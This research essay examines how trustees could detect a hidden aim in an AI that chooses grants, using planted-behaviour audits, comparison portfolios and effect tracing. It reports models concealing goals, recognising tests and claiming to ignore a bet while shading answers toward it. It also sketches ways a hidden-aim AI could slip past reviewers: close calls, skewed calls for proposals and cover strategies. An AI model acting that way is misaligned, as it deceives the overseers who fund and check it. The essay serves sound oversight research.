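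The success rate also depended on how the behaviour was planted. Averaged across tools, it was 51.3 per cent for the easiest group of models, which had learned their behaviour from documents describing it, and 22.2 per cent for the hardest group, which had learned from demonstrations and received the stronger concealment training. An AI that learned to choose grants from past decisions would also have learned from demonstrations.

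These scores are weak evidence about false positives, because every model in the benchmark had a planted behaviour and the auditor had ten guesses. At least nine of those guesses were wrong, so trustees would struggle to justify suspending an AI on such a list. Interrogation can also produce false confessions, in which a model invents a goal because the prompt demands one. In *Distillation for Incrimination and Distillation for Capabilities*, Prasanna, Tay and Westover (2026) questioned a model that had no planted behaviour, with a prompt that pressed it to reveal one. A judge counted 9 per cent of its answers as confessions to seeking users' emotional attachment and 6.5 per cent as confessions to promoting itself.

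### Preferences nobody planted

Models also show preferences that nobody planted, including when they hand out money. In *FairFund-Bench* (Lukk, 2026), 14 models rated and ranked requests for help with medical bills, rent and education, and divided $10,000 among them. When the requests in a group differed only in names that signalled race or gender, most models split the money equally. When the stories differed too, which disguised the comparison, equal splits largely disappeared and the average gap between White and other claimants rose from $36 to $121.

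Models rated Asian claimants slightly higher than White claimants when given one request at a time, but ranked them slightly lower when given several together. A reviewer could therefore find evidence of an aim to help Asian claimants or to harm them, depending on which format the reviewer chose.

The cause of a person's need had a much larger and more consistent effect. People whose hardship had an outside cause, such as a layoff, received $469 more on average than people who had brought it on themselves, such as by quitting a job. People whose problems carried a stigma, such as drinking, received a further $691 less, although those who had sought treatment recovered most of that amount. The pattern held across models and tasks. It resembles common human judgements about who deserves help, so it would strongly skew a fund's grants even without a hidden aim.

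Scoring research has a similar problem. In *Do Large Language Models Favour Any Research Topics?*, Thelwall (2026) had two models score 73,489 health and life science articles. One favoured viruses, genes and cells over surveys, patients and students. The word "virus" appeared in 8.7 per cent of its higher-scoring articles and 3.2 per cent of the others. The two models favoured different topics, so at least one of them was biased, though Thelwall acknowledges that virus research may simply be better.

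Neither experiment tested whether the models were pursuing an outcome. Betley, Treutlein and colleagues (2026) came closer in *Value Leakage*. They asked models for accurate estimates of quantities such as the number of spots on all living giraffes. In some trials, the user mentioned a bet that would send money to a good cause if the estimate was above a certain number and to a bad cause otherwise. In other trials, a low estimate would help the good cause. An unbiased model's estimates would favour the good cause half the time. Claude Opus 4.8's did so about 90 per cent of the time and GPT-5.6's about 58 per cent.

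The estimates moved in whichever direction helped the good cause, so a habit of guessing high or low cannot explain them. Claude models often revised their figures until they favored the good cause, while writing in their reasoning that they were ignoring the bet. Betley and colleagues could not tell whether these models were dishonest or unaware of what they were doing. They also could not tell whether any single answer was biased, because the bias showed only across many answers, as a tilt in a fund's grants shows only across many grants.

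Three other tests in the same study suggest where a fund might be vulnerable:

- **Labels.** A Claude agent chose the best of four answers to each maths question. One model had written all of them, but the file attributed them to different models at random. The agent picked answers labelled as coming from an older Claude model 37 per cent of the time and those labelled as coming from OpenAI's GPT-4o 26 per cent. It never told the user that labels had influenced it. In a similar test, telling the agents to load only the questions and answers removed the bias, so a fund might hide suppliers' names from its selector.
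- **Ties.** Asked to choose at random between two leisure activities, GPT-5.5 tended to pick the one it had rated higher, with a correlation of 0.82 between ratings and choices. A coin-flipping tool reduced this to 0.14. If a fund breaks ties by lottery, the AI should not run the draw in its head.
- **Effort.** Models tried to send money through a tool that always failed. They persisted longer for some recipients than for others, and persistence correlated with how much they had said they liked the recipient. A grantmaking AI could similarly help a favoured applicant by chasing its missing paperwork, which would not show in a list of grants.

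More capable models may have stronger preferences. *AI Revealed Preferences* (Wang, Lobanova and colleagues, 2026) gave 20 models forced choices between tasks and found that the strength and coherence of their preferences rose with capability.

Ordinary models will therefore show many undisclosed preferences that serve no larger purpose. A preference looks more like an aim if it reverses when the consequences reverse, as in the giraffe test, and if it persists across different kinds of decision. Betley and colleagues do not claim that the values they found would persist in this way.

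### What a grant portfolio lacks

In all the planted-aim tests, auditors could rerun the model with questions they chose, often hundreds of times. A portfolio is a single set of choices from one pool, and several aims could explain the same choices. The auditors also knew or strongly suspected that there was something to find, while most of the funds trustees would review are honest.

Trustees who control the AI could rerun it on altered applications, but it might recognise the test. Lukk cites research in which larger models recognised tests more often, and suggests this may explain the equal splits. Another possible explanation is that equal treatment is the right answer when only the names differ. In the giraffe test, adding a note that the question was part of an evaluation reduced the bias on average.

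### The missing experiment

A direct test would use simulated funds, some with a planted aim and some without. A possible starting point is the simulation in *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026), in which language models act as funders. Each funder has a stated mission, divides its capital among AI providers and explains its reasoning in up to 200 words.

For the new test, every fund would choose 200 grants from the same 1,000 applications. Researchers would pick 300 applications at random and write the supplier's AI into them, so that it had no connection with merit. They would give other applications different traits, such as a particular investor or region. Each group of funds would have a different planted aim, so that reviewers who had caught one fund would not know what to look for in the next.

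The funds would fall into three groups. Honest funds would follow only the stated aim. Since ordinary models have preferences, several models and some human panels should choose their grants. Funds with planted aims would favour a trait because of what the grants would lead to. Biased funds would show tilts of the same size for an innocent reason, such as a preference for polished prose. Without the third group, an auditor could score well by calling every tilt a hidden aim.

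The simplest way to vary how strongly the fund favours a trait is to give each application a merit score, add a bonus if it has the trait, and raise the bonus in steps. Researchers should then repeat the test with models trained to hold the planted aim, and check the training by letting clinics leave the supplier at no cost.

Simple statistics give a standard for judging the reviewers. A reviewer who knew to count supplier grants, and knew that honest funds average 60, could flag any fund with 70 or more. A reviewer who had to check 100 unrelated traits, each as common as the supplier, would need a threshold of about 80. Either threshold would flag roughly 5 per cent of honest funds.

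| Average supplier grants in tilted funds | Detected by counting only the supplier | Detected by checking 100 traits |
|---|---|---|
| 66 | 28% | 1% |
| 72 | 66% | 11% |
| 80 | 96% | 53% |
| 100 | Nearly 100% | Nearly 100% |

Reviewers who read the grants might do better than the second column by noticing which traits matter, or worse by seeing patterns in noise. The rule cannot separate planted aims from innocent biases of the same size, so asking reviewers to do so would show what their judgement adds to counting.

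Someone outside the review should assign the aims, and reviewers should not know how many funds have a hidden aim. One group of reviewers would see only the grants, a second would also see the rejected applications, and a third would see both of these and the AI's written reasons. A final group could rerun the selector, which would show how much of the auditors' success with chatbots depends on asking questions. Each reviewer would state the probability that a fund has a hidden aim and name only one possible aim.

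The score should include separate detection rates for each size of tilt and separate false-positive rates for honest and biased funds. Testing more honest funds would make their false-positive rate more precise. One false alarm among 20 honest funds would be compatible with a true rate of about 0.1 to 25 per cent, while 10 among 200 would narrow the range to 2 to 9 per cent.

Researchers should also measure whether the selectors recognise that they are being tested, as *Audit tools of the trade* (2026) does by scoring target models for signs of this awareness. In tests with pairwise choices, researchers could show every pair in both orders, as *Story Imprinting* (2026) does when models choose between two charities, so that a bias toward the first option isn't mistaken for a preference for a cause.

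Even a well-run test might overstate how often reviewers would catch a capable AI. Prasanna and colleagues note that no existing test model reliably evades audits by acting strategically, and a planted aim may be cruder than one that emerges in training. The false-positive rate would probably carry over better to real funds, because an honest selector has no aim to disguise.

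## Comparing the portfolio with what another selector would have chosen

Reviewers can learn little from a count of 80 supplier grants in the rural health fund until they know how many an honest selector would have made. They can estimate that number by having other selectors choose comparison portfolios and counting the supplier's grants in those. The best evidence that this could work comes from corporate foundations, and research on grant reviewers and AI judges suggests how reliable the comparison selectors would be.

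### Making the comparison

Reviewers first need every application, including those the AI screened out, because its shortlist may already be biased. They also need the exact wording of the aim the AI was given. Before they see the grants, they list the traits they will count, such as the supplier, the region and the type of project. Otherwise they may notice a trait because it is common and then treat its frequency as surprising.

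They then produce the comparison portfolios. A human panel can recognise a good idea that fits no formula, but reading 1,000 applications takes a long time, so the panel may have to score a random sample. Other AI models can rank the whole pool quickly and repeat the ranking under different instructions. A simple scoring rule might award points for patients reached, distance from the nearest hospital and cost per patient. This rule will leave out much of what makes a project good, but anyone can check whether it favours the supplier.

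If the fund made more supplier grants than the comparison selectors did, reviewers ask whether chance or merit could explain the difference.

### Allowing for chance and merit

Chance is easy to calculate if the trait has nothing to do with merit. An honest selector's 200 grants should then include about 60 of the supplier's projects, or 30 per cent. The standard deviation is

√(200 × 0.3 × 0.7 × 800/999) ≈ 5.8.

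The last fraction corrects for the limited pool, because each supplier project the fund picks leaves fewer for the remaining grants. An honest selector would reach a total of 80, which is about 3.4 standard deviations above 60, about once in 2,000 tries, and a total of 70, which is 1.7 standard deviations above, about once in 20.

This calculation treats the applications as separate, but they may not be. Suppose clinics apply in chains of five that share a plan and a supplier, and the fund accepts or rejects each chain as a whole. The fund then makes 40 choices instead of 200. The standard deviation rises to about 13, so 80 supplier grants are only 1.5 standard deviations above the expected number.

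Merit is harder, because the supplier's clinics may simply write better plans. Reviewers can allow for this by having a panel rate the applications without knowing which ones the fund chose, and then working out the expected number within each rating. In this example, the panel rates more of the supplier's applications as strong:

| Panel's rating | Applications | Supplier's share | Grants the fund made | Supplier grants expected |
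|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong | 250 | 40% | 130 | 52 |
| Middling | 250 | 30% | 60 | 18 |
| Weak | 500 | 25% | 10 | 2.5 |
| Total | 1,000 | 30% | 200 | 72.5 |

The expected number rises from 60 to 72.5, which puts 80 only about 1.5 standard deviations above it. A fund that looked very suspicious now looks fairly ordinary, so the result depends heavily on how well the panel can judge merit.

### Corporate foundations and members of Congress

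In *Tax-Exempt Lobbying* (2020), Bertrand, Bombardini and colleagues looked for an undisclosed purpose in the grants of 324 foundations linked to large US companies. Their data came from tax returns for 1998 to 2014, when the average foundation gave almost $6 million a year to about 125 charities. The researchers suspected that some of this money was meant to please members of Congress whose committees mattered to the company. In 2010, for example, while Walmart was fighting the card companies over fees, the Walmart Foundation gave $6,000 to a charity named after Joe Baca, a congressman on the Financial Services Committee.

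Bertrand and colleagues compared each foundation with itself at other times, rather than with another selector. For each company and each member of the House, they counted how many of the company's main lobbying issues fell under the member's committees. This count changed as members moved between committees and companies changed their priorities. They checked whether the company's foundation gave more to charities in the member's district when the count went up.

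The comparison stayed within one foundation and one district, so the result could not come from a fixed habit, such as a bank always giving generously in New York because many of its employees live there. Bertrand and colleagues also allowed for changes that affected every foundation's giving to a district and for changes in a foundation's giving everywhere. When the count of issues rose by 1 per cent, charitable giving to the district rose by 0.040 per cent, and donations from the company's political action committee, which pays for election campaigns, rose by 0.637 per cent.

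Departures from Congress provided a second test. A newcomer usually has less influence than the member who leaves, so a company has less reason to please the district. In a member's last term, charitable giving to the district was about 5 per cent lower and campaign donations were about 27 per cent lower. Both recovered as the new member gained seniority.

The third test used charities with a politician on the board or in a similar post. Members of Congress must disclose these posts. Such charities were more than four times as likely to receive corporate grants as others of similar size, sector and location. Well-connected charities may just be better at raising money, so Bertrand and colleagues again looked at changes over time. When a politician's committees covered one more of a company's issues, its foundation became about 3.5 per cent more likely to fund that politician's charity in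 a given year; the usual chance was 0.4 per cent.

To estimate how much corporate charitable giving is political, they divided its response to committee seats by the response of campaign donations, which gives 0.040/0.637, or about 6.3 per cent. This assumes that campaign donations are entirely political, that non-political charitable giving does not respond to committee seats, and that a useful seat raises the value of campaign donations and political charitable giving equally. The 95 per cent confidence interval runs from 2.7 to 10.4 per cent, and a version with fewer statistical controls gives 15.9 per cent. If a useful seat raises the value of campaign donations twice as much as that of political charitable giving, the estimate doubles to 12.6 per cent. Applied to all US corporate charitable giving in 2014, 6.3 per cent comes to about $1.13 billion, or 2.5 times what companies' political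 action committees gave to candidates.

The three tests support one another, and simple explanations such as local loyalty cannot easily account for all of them. Even so, Bertrand and colleagues describe their results as "falling short of a smoking gun". Later work examined the separate question of whether companies got anything in return by studying grantees' comments on proposed regulations.

The study also cannot show which grants were political. If one more relevant issue makes a grant 3.5 per cent more likely, only about 1 in 30 of the grants made under those conditions would not have happened otherwise. Baca's charity might have received its $6,000 anyway. The average effect could also be the same whether politics influenced every foundation a little or a few foundations a lot.

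In one robustness check, they analysed grants charity by charity with the strictest controls, and the effect of a district's committee seats was no longer statistically significant. They argue that a foundation can please the same politician through one local charity this term and another the next, so an analysis of single charities misses part of the effect. An AI that wanted a region to depend on its supplier could likewise switch between clinics, so a fund's reviewers should count grants by region and supplier as well as by grantee.

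Trustees could also look for an event that removes the reward for pursuing the hidden aim, such as a state law that lets clinics move their records to rival software for free. If the AI then funds a smaller share of the supplier's applications only in that state, merit and polished prose are unlikely to explain the drop. Such a drop could be hard to detect, because one fund may make only a handful of grants in one state, whereas Bertrand and colleagues had more than 600,000 observations.

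Combining AI-directed funds may offset some of this disadvantage. The foundations had different staff and motives, so a pattern across all of them does not show that any particular one had a hidden aim. But if the same AI model chose grants for 20 funds, all 20 portfolios would be evidence about one selector. Suppose each fund makes 64 supplier grants instead of the expected 60, which is unremarkable for a single fund. Together they are 80 above the expected total of 1,200, or about 3.1 standard deviations. A harmless bias would add up in the same way, so combining the funds can show that the model favors suppliers but not why.

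### How much honest reviewers disagree

Human panels are an imperfect standard because reviewers often disagree. *Why do reviewers disagree?* (Hesselberg, Ulleberg and colleagues, 2026) analyzed 134,991 reviews from four Norwegian funders. A single review had a reliability of 0.18 to 0.29, where 1 means that scores depend only on the application. The average of three to five reviews, the usual number per application, had a reliability of 0.50 to 0.65. Reaching 0.75, a common standard for good reliability, would take 8 to 14 reviewers per application.

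If scores have a reliability of 0.5 and follow a bell curve, two equally good panels that each chose the best 200 of 1,000 applications would share only about 87 choices. Reviewers therefore learn little when the AI rejects many of one panel's favourites, since a second panel would have done so too. The number of supplier grants varies less between panels. If the panels' disagreements have nothing to do with the supplier, each will still fund about 60 of the supplier's projects.

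Hesselberg and colleagues' results give some reason to hope that disagreements cancel out in this way. Reviewers' stable habits, such as harsh scoring, accounted for only 3.1 per cent of the variation in disagreement. Most of the disagreement was about particular applications. But a preference that all reviewers share would not show up as disagreement, so a panel that agrees perfectly could still be biased.

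Disagreement also weakens the adjustment for merit. If the panel's scores have a reliability of 0.5, adjusting for them removes only about half of any real difference in quality between the supplier's applications and the rest, and the remaining half looks like a tilt. In the earlier example, the correct expectation could be well above 72.5, and an honest AI that judged merit better than the panel would look worse than it deserved.

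More expertise may not help, since specialist reviewers in the Norwegian data disagreed roughly 15 per cent more than other reviewers did. Agreement after discussion can also be misleading. In the British applications that Thelwall, Pride and colleagues studied in *Scoring Grant Applications with Large Language Models*, final panel members agreed more than outside reviewers did (average correlations of 0.38 and 0.24), but they had seen the reviewers' scores before giving their own. A comparison panel should score the applications before it sees the fund's choices or reasons, or its agreement with the fund will prove little.

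Reviewers agree more closely in some schemes. *Peer Review Evaluation Process of Marie Curie Actions* reports high agreement among the experts who assess a group of EU research grants, even before they meet. Agreement also depends on how much the applications differ. *An experimental study of simulated grant peer review* describes seven earlier studies with reliabilities between 0.00 and 0.50, several of which covered only the best applications. Reliability was higher when reviewers scored the full range. This makes hidden aims harder to detect, because an AI can favour its supplier most safely when choosing among good applications, where reviewers agree least.

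### Deep Funding's jurors

Deep Funding already checks AI allocations against human judgement. In this experiment, AI models help divide money among the open-source projects that Ethereum, a blockchain network, depends on. Gitcoin's *Deep Funding (AI-PGF)* (2026) explains the original design, in which competing models estimate how much credit each project deserves for the software built on it. Jurors compare a random sample of projects in pairs, and the models that best predict the jurors' answers determine how to split the money. The first round set aside $170,000 for projects.

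Between December 2024 and March 2025, 51 jurors made 611 of these judgements. When two jurors compared the same pair of Ethereum's main projects, which are of similar importance, they picked the same one 63 per cent of the time, compared with the 50 per cent expected by chance. For the more varied packages that those projects rely on, they agreed 89 per cent of the time. These percentages come from only 60 and 28 pairs respectively, so the true rates could be from about 51 to 74 per cent for the main projects and from about 73 to 96 per cent for the packages. Jurors who thought for longer did not judge noticeably differently.

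Gitcoin expects the spot checks to expose any model that systematically departs from human judgement. This is plausible for pairs on which jurors agree, but a model could match the jurors on all of those and still favour one company in the close calls. Close calls are hard enough that some funders settle them by lottery, so each of those decisions would look like an ordinary difference of opinion.

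Reviewers can still check whether the disagreements favor the supplier. Suppose the AI and a juror chose differently in 100 close pairs, each with one project that involves the supplier and one that does not. If the disagreements are random, the AI should have chosen the project involving the supplier about 50 times, with a standard deviation of 5. If it did so 70 times, that is four standard deviations above the expected number, even though no single choice was unreasonable. But the jurors could be the biased ones, so a second jury should judge the same pairs.

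Deep Funding's designers have since moved towards a market, which Yeung, Lesaege and Mehta describe in *Deep Funding*. Traders, most of them probably AIs, bet on the credit that jurors would give each project. Jurors need to judge only some projects, such as those whose prices swing widely or show signs of manipulation, and anyone can pay for a ruling on a price they think is wrong. Yeung and colleagues expect a small jury to be noisy and perhaps biased. They suggest hiding the jurors' identities during trading because, although the market can average out the noise, traders who know the jurors' bias will bet on it. Trustees have a similar reason to keep the members of a comparison panel secret, because an AI that knows who will check its grants can learn which favours those members tend to overlook.

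### Using other AI models as the standard

AI models can produce many comparison portfolios quickly, but ten models are not ten independent opinions if they make the same mistakes. The usual formula for the effective number of judges is

*n*_eff = *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)ρ),

where *n* is the number of judges and ρ is the average correlation between their errors. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families judge how pairs of sentences relate, such as whether one follows from the other, and compared their answers with the majority view of 100 people. The average correlation was 0.391, so the nine models were worth about 2.2 independent judges. On this formula, even an unlimited supply of similar models would be worth only 1/0.391, or about 2.6.

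Copies of a single model are worse for this comparison. *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026) found that ten copies of one model were equivalent to about 1.4 independent forecasters, so a fund that checked its AI against other copies of it would almost always pass.

Using models from different companies is an obvious remedy, but it may not be enough. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, asked models which of two answers was better. They tested leading models alongside smaller ones that anyone can download:

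| Judges | Number | Worth in independent judges | Accuracy of majority vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small models from five developers | 5 | 2.8 | 70.5% |
| Google's Gemini models | 3 | 1.6 | 88.2% |
| Leading models from OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | 3 | 1.4 | 93.3% |
| All six leading models | 6 | 1.9 | 90.0% |
| All six leading models and the five small ones | 11 | 3.8 | 91.5% |

The leading models from three companies were the most accurate, but their errors overlapped heavily. Adding small models doubled the independent evidence because the two groups tended to err on different questions. Trustees could therefore include some small models in the comparison, even though these are worse at picking projects. They should also vary the prompt, because *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) found that mixing model families did not make errors independent when every model received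 the same one.

The experiment closest to grantmaking concerns job applications. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) had 20 models rate how well 60 résumés fitted 30 jobs, and compared a quarter of the ratings with their own. The models' errors had a correlation of about 0.65, even between models from different companies. Some of this overlap may come from mistakes in the human ratings, since every model that judged the résumé correctly would then appear to err in the same direction. In a simulation, 20 employers each used a randomly chosen model to pick the top quarter of applicants for interview. About 20 per cent of applicants got no interview. If the employers had chosen applicants at random, almost everyone would have got one.

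These experiments measured errors on separate questions, not a preference for one type of project, so their figures do not apply directly to a fund. But a preference shared by the comparison models could still distort the comparison. Suppose nine models all favor projects that involve software, and each funds about 75 of the supplier's projects. The fund's 80 then looks normal, although a selector without that preference would have funded 60. If the nine models all tended to select against software instead, each might fund only 45 of the supplier's projects, and an honest fund with 60 would look tilted toward the supplier.

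Using several unrelated selectors offers some protection. If the human panel and the scoring rule both fund about 60 supplier projects while every AI model funds about 75, the models probably share a preference or have detected something the others missed. Reviewers can then read the projects on which the two groups differ. A single average of all the selectors would hide the disagreement. There may be no neutral way to decide how an honest fund would choose, though. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) argues that whether models agree too much always depends on what the observer thinks independent models would do. Judgments about how an honest fund would choose also depend on the observer's assumptions.

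### Honest strategies and biased pools

A fund with an unusual but honest strategy will differ from every comparison portfolio. Suppose the AI concludes that rural patients suffer most from late diagnosis, and that software for reading scans is the cheapest remedy. It funds 90 of the supplier's 300 projects because most of them read scans. The human panel, the other models and the scoring rule spread their grants more evenly, so the fund is 5 standard deviations away from the comparison portfolios, even though its trustees might approve of the reason.

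Reviewers can ask the fund to explain why its choices differ, preferably by having the AI write down its strategy before it sees the applications. They then give that strategy to the comparison selectors and run the comparison again. If those selectors also fund about 90 of the supplier's projects, the strategy accounts for the tilt, and the trustees can decide whether they agree with that strategy.

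An AI with a hidden aim could write a strategy that suits its supplier, so the explanation that it is funding early diagnosis needs a separate test. Suppose another 100 applications would install a rival's equally good scan reader. A selector that aims to promote early diagnosis should fund about 30 per cent of those as well. If it funds 30 per cent of the supplier's projects and 12 per cent of the rival's, early diagnosis cannot fully explain its choices.

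A biased applicant pool has the opposite effect and makes a tilted fund look honest. Suppose the AI also drafts the call for proposals and asks for projects that "modernise clinic software". The supplier's clients submit 600 of the 1,000 applications. An honest selector would now fund about 120 of them, and so does the fund. Every comparison portfolio contains a similar number of the clients' projects, because all the selectors chose from the same skewed pool.

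To notice this, reviewers need to compare the supplier's share of the pool with its share of applications in earlier years or to other rural health funds, for example. A jump from 30 to 60 per cent would need explaining. The supplier might just have run a successful sales campaign, so reviewers would also have to find out who chose the wording of the call and which clinics received it first.

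## Following several grants to a shared effect

Comparison portfolios reveal only the traits that reviewers think to count, but several grants with no obvious trait in common can still produce one result together. In effect tracing, reviewers map each grant's plausible consequences, look for outcomes that several grants contribute to, estimate what would have happened without those grants, and ask who gains.

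### Three grants and one supplier

Suppose the rural health fund's 200 grants include these three. The first pays a college to train nurses to keep digital records, using the supplier's system. The second pays a non-profit to draw up a common record format for clinics, which only the supplier's software can read in full. The third helps sixty clinics buy the supplier's scan-reading software, and the clinics sign five-year contracts. All three grants help patients, but a count of the supplier's projects would include only the third.

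A rival then offers equally good software that would save each clinic $40,000. Each grant has added to the cost of leaving the supplier:

| Grant | Benefit to patients | Cost it adds to leaving |
|---|---|---|
| Training | Fewer errors in their records | $15,000 to retrain staff |
| Data standards | Hospitals can see their history | $20,000 to convert records |
| Clinic software | Faster diagnosis | $10,000 to end the contract early |
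| All three | | $45,000 |

With all the grants in place, a clinic would lose $5,000 overall by leaving, so it stays. If any one of the grants were removed, leaving would cost the clinic at most $35,000, less than it would gain, and it would go. A reviewer who assesses each grant as if it were the only one will find no dependence, while a reviewer who removes one grant at a time from the full set will find that each is responsible for the whole dependence. Reviewers therefore have to consider grants in combination, but 200 grants form about 1.3 million sets of three, so in practice they would start from an outcome that worries them and work backwards to the grants behind it.

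The supplier gains because it keeps 60 customers who could have saved up to $2.4 million between them by switching. That gain does not show that the AI chose the grants for this purpose, and the alternatives it passed over are more informative. Suppose the pool also held an equally good version of each of the three projects that left clinics free to switch, such as a course covering several systems. An honest selector choosing at random between the versions would have a 1 in 8 chance of picking the one that helps the supplier all three times, while an AI with the hidden aim would always do so. The likelihood ratio is therefore 8, which raises a 1 per cent suspicion to about 7.5 per cent.

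### What evidence a causal story needs

Evaluators of aid and public programmes often have to explain results that have many causes. John Mayne, an adviser on public-sector performance, describes one method for doing so in ILAC's *Contribution Analysis*, a 2008 guide from an agricultural research initiative. Evaluators write down a theory of change, which is the chain of steps by which a programme should produce its result, along with the assumptions behind each step. They gather the existing evidence, identify the weak links, look for more evidence on those, and revise the account. To conclude that the programme contributed to the result, they need evidence that:

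- the theory is plausible, and at least some of the main people involved accept it
- the programme carried out its planned activities
- the expected results followed, link by link
- other influences made no significant difference, or the account gives them their share of the credit.

For the three grants, reviewers would have to show that the college taught the course, that clinics adopted the format, and that clinics stayed with the supplier because leaving cost too much. Clinics might instead have stayed because the rival's software kept crashing. ILAC distinguishes results that a programme controls from those it influences indirectly, where other factors matter more. The fund can easily find out who took the course, but not why a clinic renewed its contract five years later.

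Process tracing examines a single case more closely. The World Bank's *Process Tracing Method in Program Evaluation* describes the theory investigators need as an explanation of how a particular intervention produced a particular outcome. Investigators break that explanation into small steps and work out what evidence each step would leave. For example, if the cost of leaving kept a clinic with the supplier, its board minutes should mention that cost.

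Some traces are more useful for ruling a story out and others for confirming it. In a hoop test, investigators look for a trace that would almost certainly exist if the story were true. An AI that wanted clinics to be dependent would very probably have known that only the supplier's software could read the new format. Suppose the chance of knowing this is 95 per cent for such an AI and 50 per cent for an honest one. Finding that the AI knew gives a likelihood ratio of only 1.9, but finding that it did not know gives 0.1, which nearly rules the story out.

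Smoking-gun evidence, by contrast, matters mainly when it is found. Suppose 20 per cent of AIs with the hidden aim, but only 0.5 per cent of honest ones, would leave a note favouring the format because it made clinics less likely to leave. Finding the note gives a likelihood ratio of 40 and would raise the suspicion from 7.5 per cent to about 76 per cent. Not finding it gives a ratio of 0.8, which lowers the suspicion only slightly.

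Neither process tracing nor contribution analysis measures the size of an effect well. Raimondo's *Process Tracing* explains that the method addresses how and why an intervention worked rather than how much impact it had. Befani and Mayne's *Process Tracing and Contribution Analysis* combines the two methods, but only to increase confidence that an intervention had an impact. In practice, the World Bank's evaluators reviewed their own work and found that they used contribution analysis too little or inconsistently.

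Both methods usually start from a programme's declared goal. Reviewers who suspect a hidden aim have to supply the goal themselves, which makes it much easier to find a story that fits. BetterEvaluation's *Process tracing and Bayesian updating for impact evaluation* recommends a variant with explicit criteria for collecting evidence, partly to reduce this kind of confirmation bias. Reviewers of a fund could write down what would count against their story before they open the files.

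### From corporate grants to federal rules

Economists have traced many grants to a shared effect in US regulation. Federal agencies must publish most proposed rules, then accept and consider public comments on them. An agency may take a company's argument more seriously if an apparently independent charity makes it too. In *Hall of Mirrors*, Bertrand, Bombardini and colleagues (2021) asked whether companies' charitable grants lead charities to make the companies' arguments. Four of the five economists also wrote the 2020 study of corporate giving in congressional districts.

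The researchers collected the comments posted on the government's main website for rulemaking from 2003 to 2016, about 981,000 of which appeared to come from organisations. Of the 1,397 large companies they studied, 532 had charitable foundations. Foundations' tax returns list every grant above $5,000 but identify the recipient only by name, city and state, so the researchers matched these details to a national list of non-profits. They then matched the non-profits and companies to the comments, using software that can match different spellings and correcting some matches by hand. They found that 892 of the companies and 11,002 of the grantees had commented at least once.

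In an average year, the chance that a particular company and a particular non-profit commented on the same rule was 0.175 per cent. When the company's foundation had given the non-profit money that year or the year before, the chance was 1.167 percentage points higher. Shared interests could explain much of this gap, since a drug company and a health charity both care about drug rules. Bertrand and colleagues therefore compared each pair with itself in other years. The gap shrank to 0.133 points, still 76 per cent of the average rate. When they also allowed for years in which either organisation was unusually active, the gap was 46 per cent of the average rate. In that strictest version, grants made the year after the comments were not associated with commenting on the same rule.

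The researchers next tested whether the comments used similar language. They reduced each comment to a list of numbers that summarised its vocabulary and gave rare words more weight. For two comments with lists *a* and *b*, the similarity is

cos θ = (*a* · *b*) / (|*a*| |*b*|),

which is 1 when the two lists have the same proportions. With controls for the company, the grantee and the rule, comments were 4.7 per cent of a standard deviation more similar after a recent grant. When the researchers compared each pair with itself, the increase was 6.1 per cent, though it was statistically significant only at the 10 per cent level. When they compared only similar companies and non-profits writing to the same agency, it was 3.2 per cent. Removing each organisation's usual style raised all three figures slightly.

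These effects are small. If similarity follows a bell curve, an increase of 6.1 per cent of a standard deviation would move a typical pair from the 50th percentile to about the 52nd. Similar words can also express opposite views, so the researchers measured how negative each comment was. They found no sign that grantees systematically contradicted their donors, and no measurable shift in the grantees' tone towards the donors'.

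The last test compared companies' comments with the discussion of arguments that an agency publishes with each final rule. After allowing for differences between companies and between rules, a company's comment was 16 per cent of a standard deviation closer to this discussion if at least one of its recent grantees had also commented on the rule. Removing each commenter's usual style reduced the figure to 11 per cent, and allowing for what the company spent on lobbying the agency made almost no difference. Agencies that normally name commenters also cited a company 33 per cent more often if one of its recent grantees had commented. When the researchers included agencies that rarely name anyone, the estimates for citations were much smaller and some were not significant.

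The researchers showed that companies whose grantees commented got more attention from the agencies, but they did not show that those companies got the rules they wanted. They compared comments with the agencies' discussions of the rules because the rules themselves are too technical for this kind of comparison. The Washington Post's *Some corporations use charitable donations to tilt regulations* (2019), which covered an earlier version of the study, went beyond this evidence in reporting that final rules were more likely to reflect the donor's views.

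### Whether the money changed the comments

Grantees usually deny that donations affect their positions. In 2011 a Louisiana homeless shelter supported a merger between the phone companies AT&T and T-Mobile, five months after AT&T gave it $50,000. Its director said the money was "in no way connected with what we did", according to The Washington Post. GLAAD, a gay rights group that had also taken AT&T's money, denied setting policy to suit its sponsors, although its president and several board members resigned over the affair. AT&T also denied any quid pro quo.

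The Greenlining Institute, which campaigns for access to housing and credit, received $150,000 from Bank of America in 2010. The next year, both opposed parts of a proposed rule on mortgage lending. In Chicago Booth's *Lobbying's Secret Frontier*, the institute says that its funders have never influenced its advocacy and that it regards similar comments from banks as a sign that it has persuaded them. Measuring the similarity between comments cannot show who persuaded whom.

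Companies might also fund groups that already agree with them. A grant could then pay for the staff time to write a comment without changing its content. Bertrand and colleagues reply that the same company and group wrote more similar comments after a grant than at other times, even though their general agreement had not changed. They concede that a company could time its grants for when a rule on which the two agree comes up, and they call their evidence "circumstantial". In an earlier working paper, they went further and suggested that companies use grants strategically to induce favourable comments.

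Better evidence of intent comes from documents and witnesses. The Mobil Foundation's file on its 1994 grants includes a paragraph headed "Benefits to Mobil" for most of them. The foundation justified $15,000 for the Academy of Natural Sciences partly by the academy's potential to challenge the environmental regulator behind the scenes. In Florida, a branch of the civil rights group NAACP received $225,000 from a power company and opposed stronger energy-efficiency goals. The branch's director later said it had to support the utilities' position if it wanted the money. Bertrand and colleagues chose their cases because the evidence had become public, so the cases do not show how common such arrangements are.

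Whether a grant changes the recipient's mind matters less for an AI-directed fund. If the AI wants clinics to depend on its supplier, it can fund a college that already prefers the supplier's system, and the college can truthfully say that nobody influenced its course. Reviewers should instead ask whether the college would have taught the course without the grant. If it would have, the grant added nothing to the clinics' dependence, whatever the AI intended.

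### Funding a whole movement

Researchers have also linked grants to the texts of an entire political movement. In *Obstructing action*, Brulle, Hall and colleagues (2021) studied 128 US organisations that they classed as opposing action on climate change. They used tax records and foundations' own lists to identify 49,354 grants, worth $2.65 billion, from 3,787 foundations between 2003 and 2018. They also downloaded more than 615,000 documents from the organisations' websites.

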